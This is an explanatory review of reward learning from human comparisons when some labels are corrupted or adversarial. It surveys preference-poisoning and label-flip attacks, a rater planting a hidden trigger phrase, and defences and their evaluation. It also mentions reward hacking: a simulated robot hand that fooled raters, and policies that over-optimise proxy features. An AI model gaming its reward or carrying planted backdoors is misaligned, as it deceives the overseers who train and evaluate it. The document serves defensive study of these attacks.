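# Evaluating Robust Reward Learning from Adversarial Human Feedback When the True Reward Is Unknown

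## Learning a reward from human comparisons, and who might corrupt it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers, from people's judgements, a function that scores how good an output is. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. People compare the model's answers, and a reward learner fits a scoring function to their choices. The developer then trains the model to score well or selects its highest-scoring answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) already described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

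Flaws in the comparisons carry over into the learned reward function. Some raters hurry, some have a stake in the outcome, and a few may be hostile. An evaluator who had the correct scores could easily find the resulting errors, but developers learn rewards from people because nobody can write those scores down. Evaluators therefore have to use other methods, each of which relies on assumptions that an attacker may be able to exploit.

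### From preference pairs to a policy

Reward learning starts with preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label that records which one a rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, relied on a team of about 40 contractors for its human data. To produce the pairs, they ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A neural network called the reward model then learns from the pairs to give every answer a single number.

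Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{R^*(x,y_1)} + e^{R^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R^*(x,y_1) - R^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward, the function whose scores exactly match the preferences of the intended people. Raters split evenly between two answers with equal reward. If the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and a difference of 3 raises this to about 0.95.

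Training looks for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded labels most probable. It does this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers and seven prefer the first. The best-fitting difference is $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. If an attacker reverses two of those seven labels, the difference drops to zero, and a third reversal puts the worse answer on top.

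The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. (A policy is the system whose behaviour the developer trains or selects to score well.) The absolute score of a single answer therefore means little, and two reward models can give quite different scores while ranking every pair the same way.

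The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. To compare methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far each moves the output distribution from the original model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 0.64 when choosing among 4 answers and 5.9 when choosing among 1,000.

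Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers that the starting model tends to write, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different.

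Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two answers. What remains is a loss that the developer can apply to the policy directly:

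$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In DPO, a false label changes the policy directly, with no separate reward model whose scores someone could inspect first. An evaluator can still compute the implied reward from the log-ratios.

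### What an evaluator would like to measure

The proxy reward is the learned reward that the policy optimises. The main quantity of interest is regret, which is how much less true reward the resulting policy obtains than the best available policy. Computing regret requires the true reward, $R^*$. Pairwise accuracy is much easier to compute because it needs only labels. It is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher.

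A reward model can have high accuracy and still lead to high regret. Suppose four answers have true rewards 10, 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model's only mistake is to swap the top two. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, but best-of-4 returns the answer with true reward 2, so the regret is 8. If the true rewards were 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same mistake would give a regret of 1. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove more generally that a small pairwise error does not guarantee small regret in expected true reward. They propose measuring win-rate instead, which is how often the policy's output beats a reference output, and show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win-rate.

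On *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, one strong model reached an average pairwise accuracy of 69.97%, but even the best model picked the best of four answers only 49.27% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy can still be useful, since *RewardBench 2* (2025), another accuracy benchmark, found its scores strongly predictive of best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, it found that performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same base model.

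Researchers who want to measure regret directly usually set up experiments in which they know the true reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, then used the gold model to score the results of optimising against the proxies. Past some point, higher proxy scores came with lower gold scores, which is known as over-optimisation. However, the gold model is only a substitute for human judgement, and outside such experiments there is no equivalent to score the results.

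### Why the true reward is missing

Comparisons show which answer a person picked but very little about how much the choice mattered. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always recognise that outputs of type A are worth 1. Outputs of type B are worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge them worth 0. Most comparisons then favour A, although the average judged value of B is 4. Sriraman and Block ask whether a true numerical reward exists at all, beyond the ordering it induces, when nobody observes the numbers. This question matters less for a practical evaluation than it may seem to, because the evaluator lacks the reward function either way.

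People also disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Casper and colleagues cite rates from 63% to 77% across three projects. So a label that contradicts the majority could be an error, an attack or somebody's honest taste. Using one reward function for everyone also requires deciding whose preferences count and how to weigh them.

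Judgements also depend on how a question is asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) draws on psychological research in which people construct their preferences as they answer, so the wording and order of questions affect what they choose. Such unstable choices also limit what held-out labels can prove.

Developers often resort to training a policy and asking people whether they like its outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that this test relies on human approval, the same signal used in training, so when the training fails, the test tends to fail too.

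### Five sources of corrupted comparisons

Careless raters change only their own labels, mostly without regard to content. Raters are often paid per example, which rewards haste. If carelessness reverses one label in ten at random, a true 73% preference shows up as 68%, and the fitted reward difference shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half the labels flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates this noise from adversarial flips. The distinction matters because more data from more people helps against random noise, but it helps less when raters make the same mistake. Casper and colleagues mention annotators who came to prefer evasive answers because their task was to pick text that met certain constraints.

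Raters who copy a language model also control only their own labels, but their errors are correlated because many may be consulting the same model. Agreement between two raters is then not evidence that either read the answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model on a summarisation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. That figure is three years old and concerns writing, so it is a poor guide to the rate in preference labelling. Copying is harder to detect in preference labelling because, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, the usual detectors look for patterns in text, which multiple-choice labels don't contain.

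A self-interested rater misreports a real preference to pull the final policy toward it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this rater as answering consistently according to a false reward function, about pairs chosen by someone else. The obvious tactic is to exaggerate. Such raters don't want to harm the other raters, and they stop lying once it no longer benefits them.

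Hostile raters and platforms get most of their power from choosing which labels to flip. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can flip up to $B$ labels in the part of the dataset it can reach, but cannot alter the answers. The attacker could gain this access through fake accounts, malware on raters' devices or bribes, and the cost of each limits $B$. A labelling platform could tamper with more labels, because it handles the work of many honest raters. In a test on safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to promote or demote a chosen answer in the reward model's ranking with complete success. This result comes from a single run, and the dataset's many repeated answers made the attack easier.

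Some attackers can add data too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes label flips from data injection, in which the attacker appends new outputs and preferences. Casper and colleagues describe how a malicious rater who holds open conversations with the model could plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. Label flips are the more constrained attack, but in a simplified version of DPO each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current policy, so the attacker can calculate that change in advance.

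Even when every rater is honest and attentive, the trained model can distort the comparisons by changing which pairs they see. The InstructGPT team collected some comparisons on outputs of its already trained policies, and according to Casper and colleagues, such a loop can compound its own errors. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the outputs, features it underrates disappear, and raters can't correct mistakes about answers they no longer see. The model may also learn behavior that merely looks good to raters. In one robotics experiment, a simulated hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to an object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on a flat image.

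### Two questions about one learner

Does the learner capture the intended preferences? And how far could an attacker move it? The answer to the second is the learner's manipulation resistance, meaning how little a stated attacker with a stated budget can shift the learned reward or the resulting policy. For an attacker who may flip at most $B$ labels in a dataset $D$, an evaluator would look for

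$$\max_{\tilde D}\; d\big(\hat r(\tilde D),\, \hat r(D)\big),$$

where $\tilde D$ ranges over the datasets the attacker could produce and $d$ measures how much the reward, or the policy's behaviour, has changed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) approaches the same quantity from the other end, by fixing the reward function an attacker wants and asking for the fewest flips that produce it. The true reward appears in neither version. That makes the second question more tractable than the first, although the original data $D$ may already be corrupt, and a large movement is not by itself a harmful one.

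A learner can do well on the first question and badly on the second. Suppose a learner fits a reward to each of ten raters separately and averages the results. Nine raters value policy A above policy B by 1 point, and the tenth values B above A by 1. With honest labels, the average correctly favours A by 0.8. An honest tenth rater would pick B in 73% of comparisons. If that rater always picks B instead, the Bradley–Terry estimate of their preference has no finite value and rises to whatever cap the learner imposes. With a cap of 10, the average favours B by 0.1, and choosing B loses the group 0.8 points per rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a stronger result for a published method that maximises the raters' average reward. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce that average to nearly zero when a nearly maximal one was available, by overstating an interest in a feature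 that none of the raters cares about.

A learner that follows one fixed rater and ignores the other nine fails in the opposite way. It is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by lying, but if the fixed rater is the tenth, it picks B against the wishes of everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof learner achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. They derive this from a classic theorem about voting, which says that a rule no voter can game must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Under further assumptions, a rule they build on medians comes close to both strategyproofness and the best average reward. The one-rater learner is also resistant only to raters who lie for their own benefit, and an attacker who bribes its one rater controls it completely.

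## Tests with a simulated true reward

In the usual test of a robust learner, the experimenter picks a reward function and treats it as the true reward. A simulated rater labels pairs of outputs according to that function, and the experimenter corrupts some of the labels by a known rule. The learner trains on the corrupted dataset, and the experimenter scores the resulting policy with the original reward. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with an ordinary learner to see how much the defence helped.

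### Gold reward models and over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for language models, though they weren't studying attacks. They used a gold model to measure over-optimisation because human raters would have cost too much. The gold model's labels contained no noise, so the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as better. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

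Let $t$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(t) = t\,(a - b\,t), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(t) = t\,(a - b\log t),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the optimisation method and the proxy model. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $t = a/2b$ and falls back to the starting model's level at $t = a/b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about best-of-1,400, and drawing more samples makes the chosen answers worse. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at $t = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $N = 60{,}000$, where it predicted the gold scores well.

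Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers in which a feature that accompanied quality in the training data, such as length, no longer does. An attacker who teaches a reward model to overrate some feature would create the same kind of error on purpose. Independent random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. For example, an answer whose proxy score is 4 above average has an expected gold score 2 above average.

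In these tests, the KL penalty in the usual training objective had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not measurably raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although this may depend on the training settings. More comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, D\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 25%. A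 policy whose KL divergence goes far above $\log M$ gains nothing more and risks over-optimisation. The theory allows for random Bradley–Terry noise in the labels, but not for an attacker who picks which labels to change.

DPO over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's outputs to the dataset's answers as a stand-in for the gold reward.

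Because the gold model is a learned reward model, its mistakes count as correct, and the experiment cannot detect a policy that exploits the difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, which could make a proxy track the gold model more closely than it would track human raters. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, which may reduce the correlation, but the gold model's mistakes still count as correct.

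### R3M: a correction term for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a simulated truth to test a defence against wrong labels. Their method, R3M, adds a perturbation term $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry model for each labelled pair:

$$P(y_{w,i} \succ y_{l,i}) = \sigma(m_i + \delta_i), \qquad m_i = \hat r(y_{w,i}) - \hat r(y_{l,i}).$$

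When $\delta_i$ is zero, this is the ordinary model. A large positive $\delta_i$ makes the recorded label probable even if the learned reward favours the other output, so the learner can account for a false label without bending the reward to fit it. With no restriction, the learner could account for every label this way and learn nothing. R3M therefore charges for each perturbation and minimises

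$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log \sigma(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

The charge is an $\ell_1$ penalty, meaning that it grows with the absolute size of each term. The first small step away from zero already costs $\lambda$ per unit, and for most labels the improvement in fit isn't worth that price. Their terms stay at exactly zero. For a fixed reward function, the best value is

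$$\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i,\; 0\}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ the threshold is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A label whose winner leads by more than that gets no correction, while one whose winner trails by 1 gets a correction of 1.41. Training alternates between applying this formula and taking a gradient step on the reward model, so the extra computation is negligible. R3M limits each label's influence on the reward by keeping its gradient at or below $\lambda$, whereas in ordinary fitting the gradient from a badly contradicted label approaches 1.

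This cap helps when false labels are a minority among comparable ones. In the earlier example, seven of ten labels on one pair favor the better answer. R3M with $\lambda = 0.4$ widens that answer's fitted lead from 0.85 to 1.58 because it discounts the three labels for the worse answer. If an attacker flips three of the seven, ordinary fitting scores the worse answer 0.41 higher, and R3M scores it 1.01 higher. The four labels that R3M then marks as corrupted are all honest. In a real dataset, labels on similar pairs also affect the fitted reward and could correct the mistake if the attacker has not changed them.

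Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward as data accumulate if the number of corrupted labels, $s$, grows more slowly than the dataset. Their bound on the squared error contains a term proportional to $s/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. If $s$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, a dataset of 10,000 pairs could contain 100 bad labels and a dataset of a million could contain 1,000, so $s/n$ falls from 1% to 0.1%. If one rater in ten is hostile, $s/n$ stays at 10% regardless of dataset size. The proof also assumes a fixed limit on the size of each true perturbation, and the bound's constant grows exponentially with that limit. This assumption excludes an attacker who dictates a label with certainty, which would correspond to an infinite perturbation.

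The theorem also supports R3M less than it appears to. In the notation above, it sets $\lambda = 1$ (the paper writes this as $1/n$ because its formula doesn't average the penalty). At that value, any perturbation adds more to the penalty than it gains in fit, because the gain per unit is always below 1. Every $\delta_i$ is therefore zero, and R3M becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with a limit on the size of the rewards. Since ordinary fitting has the same guarantee, support for the perturbation terms has to come from the experiments.

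### R3M on simulated robots and human data

In the robotics experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used the simulator's own reward function as the true reward. They computed labels from this reward, corrupted them in three ways, and used them to train policies for three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A "stochastic" rater makes more mistakes on close calls, a "myopic" rater puts too much weight on the end of each clip, and an "irrational" rater gets the clearest comparisons wrong. The score is the learned policy's true return divided by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

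At the stochastic rater's noisiest setting, ordinary fitting scored 0.79 on HalfCheetah and R3M scored 0.89. On Ant, they scored 0.53 and 0.66. The irrational rater is the closest to an attacker, because it flips the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences. Its lightest setting corrupted 6.25% of the data, which implies batches of 64 pairs, so the other two settings flipped 12.5% and 25%.

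| Task | 6.25% flipped: ordinary / R3M | 12.5% flipped: ordinary / R3M | 25% flipped: ordinary / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M does better in eight of the nine cells, but at 25% both learners have lost most of the achievable return, and on HalfCheetah the spread between runs is larger than the gap between the methods. The damage from the same share of flips also varies widely between tasks. At 6.25%, ordinary fitting keeps 94% of the return on HalfCheetah and 19% on Hopper. Part of that difference may arise because Hopper is hard to learn from comparisons even without flips, but a tolerance measured on one task is still a poor guide to another.

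For each learner, Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings whose policy earned the highest return. This is a fair way to compare two methods at their best, but a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do it and would have to choose $\lambda$ some other way. The researchers report that values of $\lambda$ near the selected ones also beat the baseline, which makes the problem less serious.

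Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on existing human comparisons of dialogues and summaries. These tasks had no simulated true reward, so Claude 3 Sonnet judged the outputs on 800 prompts per task. R3M-DPO beat the reference model on 64.1% of dialogue prompts, compared with 59.9% for plain DPO. On summaries the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%, and a method that trains twice and filters out doubtful pairs in between scored slightly higher, at 62.6%. If the two dialogue win rates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the improvement of about 4 points is suggestive but not conclusive.

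R3M assigned positive perturbations to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, and the authors conclude that the perturbation terms identify wrong annotations. This conclusion is broader than the evidence supports, because a positive $\delta_i$ means only that the learned reward doesn't score the recorded winner far enough above the loser. An honest rater with unusual taste would produce many such labels, and agreement between the learned reward and an LLM judge cannot distinguish that rater from a careless or hostile one. The authors also flipped labels in these datasets and again found that R3M-DPO did better than DPO, but they chose the flips at random rather than adversarially.

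### A share of the data or a number of flips

R3M's theory assumes that corruption becomes rarer as the dataset grows. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that an attacker inspects the finished dataset and rewrites up to a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. The attacker may alter the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. This model fits a hostile group that makes up a constant share of the raters, or a platform with access to part of the data.

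Their simplest defence fits the reward by trimmed likelihood. The learner looks for the reward parameters that best explain some subset containing a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the pairs:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(o_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the recorded preference. In practice it alternates between keeping the pairs that the current reward finds most probable and refitting on those. To guard against altered behaviour records, it also filters the data first. A separate method for robust offline reinforcement learning then turns the reward into a policy.

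The guarantee depends on coverage, roughly how well the recorded behaviour spans what a good policy needs to do. If the comparisons vary in every relevant direction, the bound on lost true reward grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the share of comparisons that are corrupted. Under two weaker conditions, it grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or, for small $\varepsilon$, as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore cuts the bound by about 50%, 29% or 16%, respectively. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, adding more comparisons does not bring any of these bounds to zero. The bounds also assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the learner knows $\varepsilon$. An experimenter can supply this value in a test, but a developer would have to guess it.

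Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, count flips instead of fractions. Their learner collects labels as it acts. In each of $K$ episodes a rater compares what the learner did with a fixed reference, and an adversary who sees the honest answer may reverse it, at most $C$ times in total. The aim is to do well in bad cases: performance is the average true reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means the worst tenth. Ni and Lai prove that with high probability the regret summed over all episodes is at most of order

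$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

up to logarithms and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ is the least rate at which a rater's choice probability responds to a difference in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second is the cost of the attack. Setting them equal cancels $d$ and $\kappa$ and leaves

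$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} = \frac{C}{\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C = \sqrt{\alpha K}.$$

With 10,000 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, corruption dominates the bound after about 32 flips, or 0.32% of the labels. With a million episodes, it dominates after 316 flips, or 0.03%. With more data, the learner can absorb more flips, but they make up a smaller share of the labels. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$ and the bound on average regret per episode never falls to zero, as in the results of Mandal and colleagues.

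The figure of 32 comes from an upper bound and leaves out constants and logarithms. Ni and Lai do not show that an attacker could cause that much regret.

A false label does the most harm when the learner has little other information about the behaviour being compared, so the defence reduces the weight of such comparisons before the learner receives their labels. Ni and Lai tested this in a small simulated problem with two reward features, 6,000 episodes, $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20 flipped labels. When the learner knew how its actions led to outcomes, its average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally.

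A third learner, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either of the other two. It maintained a set of plausible reward functions, which was smaller because it made no allowance for false labels, and the smaller set led to less exploration. However, at 80 flips the set failed to contain the true reward throughout training in all ten trials. An evaluator who looked only at regret in this problem could have chosen this learner despite its unreliable set. The experimenters could detect the failure because the reward was simulated and they knew its true parameters.

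### Attackers who know the defence

In a serious test, the attacker knows the defence and chooses flips to defeat it, because many defences look good against an attack designed for something else. The proofs in two 2026 papers allow for such an attacker. Ni and Lai's adversary may use the whole history, the honest label and the weight that the learner has already given the comparison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives guarantees that hold for every set of at most $B$ flips, including one chosen by someone who knows the algorithm.

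The second paper's main method turns the fixed gradient shift that attackers can exploit in simplified, log-linear DPO into a defence. The size of the shift depends on how different the two answers are but not on which one the rater preferred. The defender can therefore rank all $N$ pairs by their potential impact without knowing which labels are false, and delete the top $B$. Whatever the attacker flips among the remaining pairs then moves the average gradient by at most

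$$\frac{B\,h}{N - B},$$

where $h$ is the largest impact score left after trimming. The deletions also distort the result when labels are clean, and the full guarantee includes a separate term for that.

Trimming does not always improve the worst case. With plain DPO, flipping $B$ labels can shift the average gradient by at most $B/N$ times the mean score of the top $B$ pairs. Trimming lowers this bound only if $h$, the highest remaining score, is below $(N-B)/N$ times that mean. For example, if an attacker can flip 30% of the labels, $h$ must be less than 70% of the deleted pairs' mean score. When most pairs have similar scores, trimming can raise the bound because the attacker can flip the same number of labels in a smaller dataset.

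The main experiments cover less than the proofs do. The researchers took 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from real users' comparisons, and flipped the labels on 48,000 of them. They then measured the KL divergence, over sets of candidate answers, between the resulting policy and one that DPO learned from the original labels. When the attack targeted the highest-impact pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO and 0.018 with trimming. But trimming was set to delete 48,000 of the highest-impact pairs, so it removed essentially everything the attacker had changed. When the attack steered the policy toward a chosen target, the divergence was 0.118 for trimming with added regularisation (a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters) and 0.130 for regularisation alone.

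An attacker who knew the trimming rule would leave the top 48,000 pairs alone and choose among the rest. The two attacks in these main experiments are fixed and don't do this. Ni and Lai likewise took their attack rules from earlier work on a simpler problem. The proofs in both papers cover an informed attacker, but the main experiments don't measure how much damage one would do. Simulation would make this easy to measure, since the experimenter can give the attacker the defence's code and repeat the attack as often as necessary.

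### Does it take a simulation?

Only a simulation gives exact regret and lets an experimenter check whether a learner's confidence set contained the truth. The best argument for these tests combines the point about regret with the claim that only a simulation lets an experimenter change one thing at a time. However, the regret is exact only for the reward the experimenter chose. Even in the R3M robotics tests, the comparison was with another trained policy, which may not have been the best available.

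A controlled comparison can directly measure manipulation resistance on human data without a true reward. The DPO experiment on Stanford Human Preferences changed a known set of labels, kept the rest of the data and the training procedure fixed, and measured how far the policy moved. Blind tests with planted attacks could apply the same idea to a working system. This method can't show whether the original labels were good, because a policy that stays close to the one trained on them inherits their faults.

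A simulation can show how a learner behaves under the corruption the experimenter specified. Applying the result elsewhere means assuming that real raters, rewards and attacks resemble the simulated ones. Gao and colleagues' simulated rater never errs, most of the others err according to a formula, and none prefers an answer merely because it looks right. Ni and Lai's test has two reward features, which the learner knows in advance. Which method did better also depended on the attack. Adding regularisation made trimming less effective when the flips hit the highest-impact pairs, but it helped against the targeted attack.

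The simulated datasets also lack a record of who gave each label, which real platforms usually have. R3M and the trimming methods evaluate each label separately, so they treat ten suspicious labels from one account the same as ten from different people. Methods that learn a signed trust value for each rater can use this record, and can even learn from a rater who reliably answers the opposite of the truth.

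## Hostile and strategic raters: what the comparisons alone cannot settle

A reward learner can use labels from hostile raters if those raters are known to be hostile. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proposes TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), which fits one reward function for all raters and a separate trust value for each. However, TTP has to identify the hostile raters from the same labels it uses to learn the reward.

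### A trust value that can turn negative

For rater $k$ and two outputs whose rewards differ by $\Delta R = R(y_1) - R(y_2)$, TTP assumes

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } y_1) = \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R).$$

A trust value $\alpha_k$ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and a value of 0 describes a rater who picks either answer with equal probability. A value of −1 describes a rater with reversed preferences, who picks the better answer 27% of the time when an honest rater would pick it 73% of the time.

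Training adjusts the trust values and the reward together by gradient descent. For one label, with $y = 1$ if the rater preferred the first output and $y = 0$ otherwise, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trust value is

$$\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R.$$

Suppose the current reward puts the first output ahead by 1 and the rater's trust value is 0, so the model predicts an even split. The gradient is −0.5 if the rater picks the first output, which raises the trust value, and +0.5 if the rater picks the second, which lowers it. For a rater who answers at random, these changes cancel on average. If that rater's trust value has drifted up to 0.5, the model predicts 62% agreement but the rater agrees only 50% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.12 and training moves the value back toward zero.

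All of these updates depend on how well a rater agrees with the learner's current reward estimate, which may not resemble the true reward.

Doubling every trust value and halving every reward difference would leave the predictions unchanged, so TTP squeezes the trust values into the range from −1 to 1 and divides them by the largest magnitude. It also gives less weight to raters with trust near zero when it updates the reward, because their answers add mostly noise.

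### One set of labels and two opposite rewards

Fixing the scale does not fix the sign. If the learner reverses the sign of the reward and of every trust value, the product stays the same:

$$(-\alpha_k)(-\Delta R) = \alpha_k\,\Delta R.$$

Every label therefore has the same probability under $(R, \alpha)$ as under $(-R, -\alpha)$. Suppose the true reward puts answer A ahead of answer B by 1, raters 1 and 2 are honest, and rater 3 is hostile. Two explanations fit:

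| Explanation | Reward of A minus reward of B | Trust in raters 1, 2, 3 | Chance that raters 1, 2, 3 pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | 73%, 73%, 27% |
| Reversed | −1 | −1, −1, 1 | 73%, 73%, 27% |

If an evaluator collects one new label from each rater and gets A, A and B, the probability of that result is $0.73^3 \approx 0.39$ under both explanations. If all three raters pick B, it is about 0.05 under both. The two explanations also give equal probabilities for pairs that the learner has never seen, so held-out likelihood, a standard check on a statistical model, can never distinguish them. But the resulting policies are opposites. One that maximises the reversed reward picks B every time, and in general it optimises for the worst outputs available.

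An evaluator who ignores the trust values and counts how often raters pick the answer with the higher reward still has to assume that honest raters outnumber hostile ones. In this example, the intended reward matches 58% of the raters' choices and the reversed reward matches 42%, only because there are more honest raters than hostile ones.

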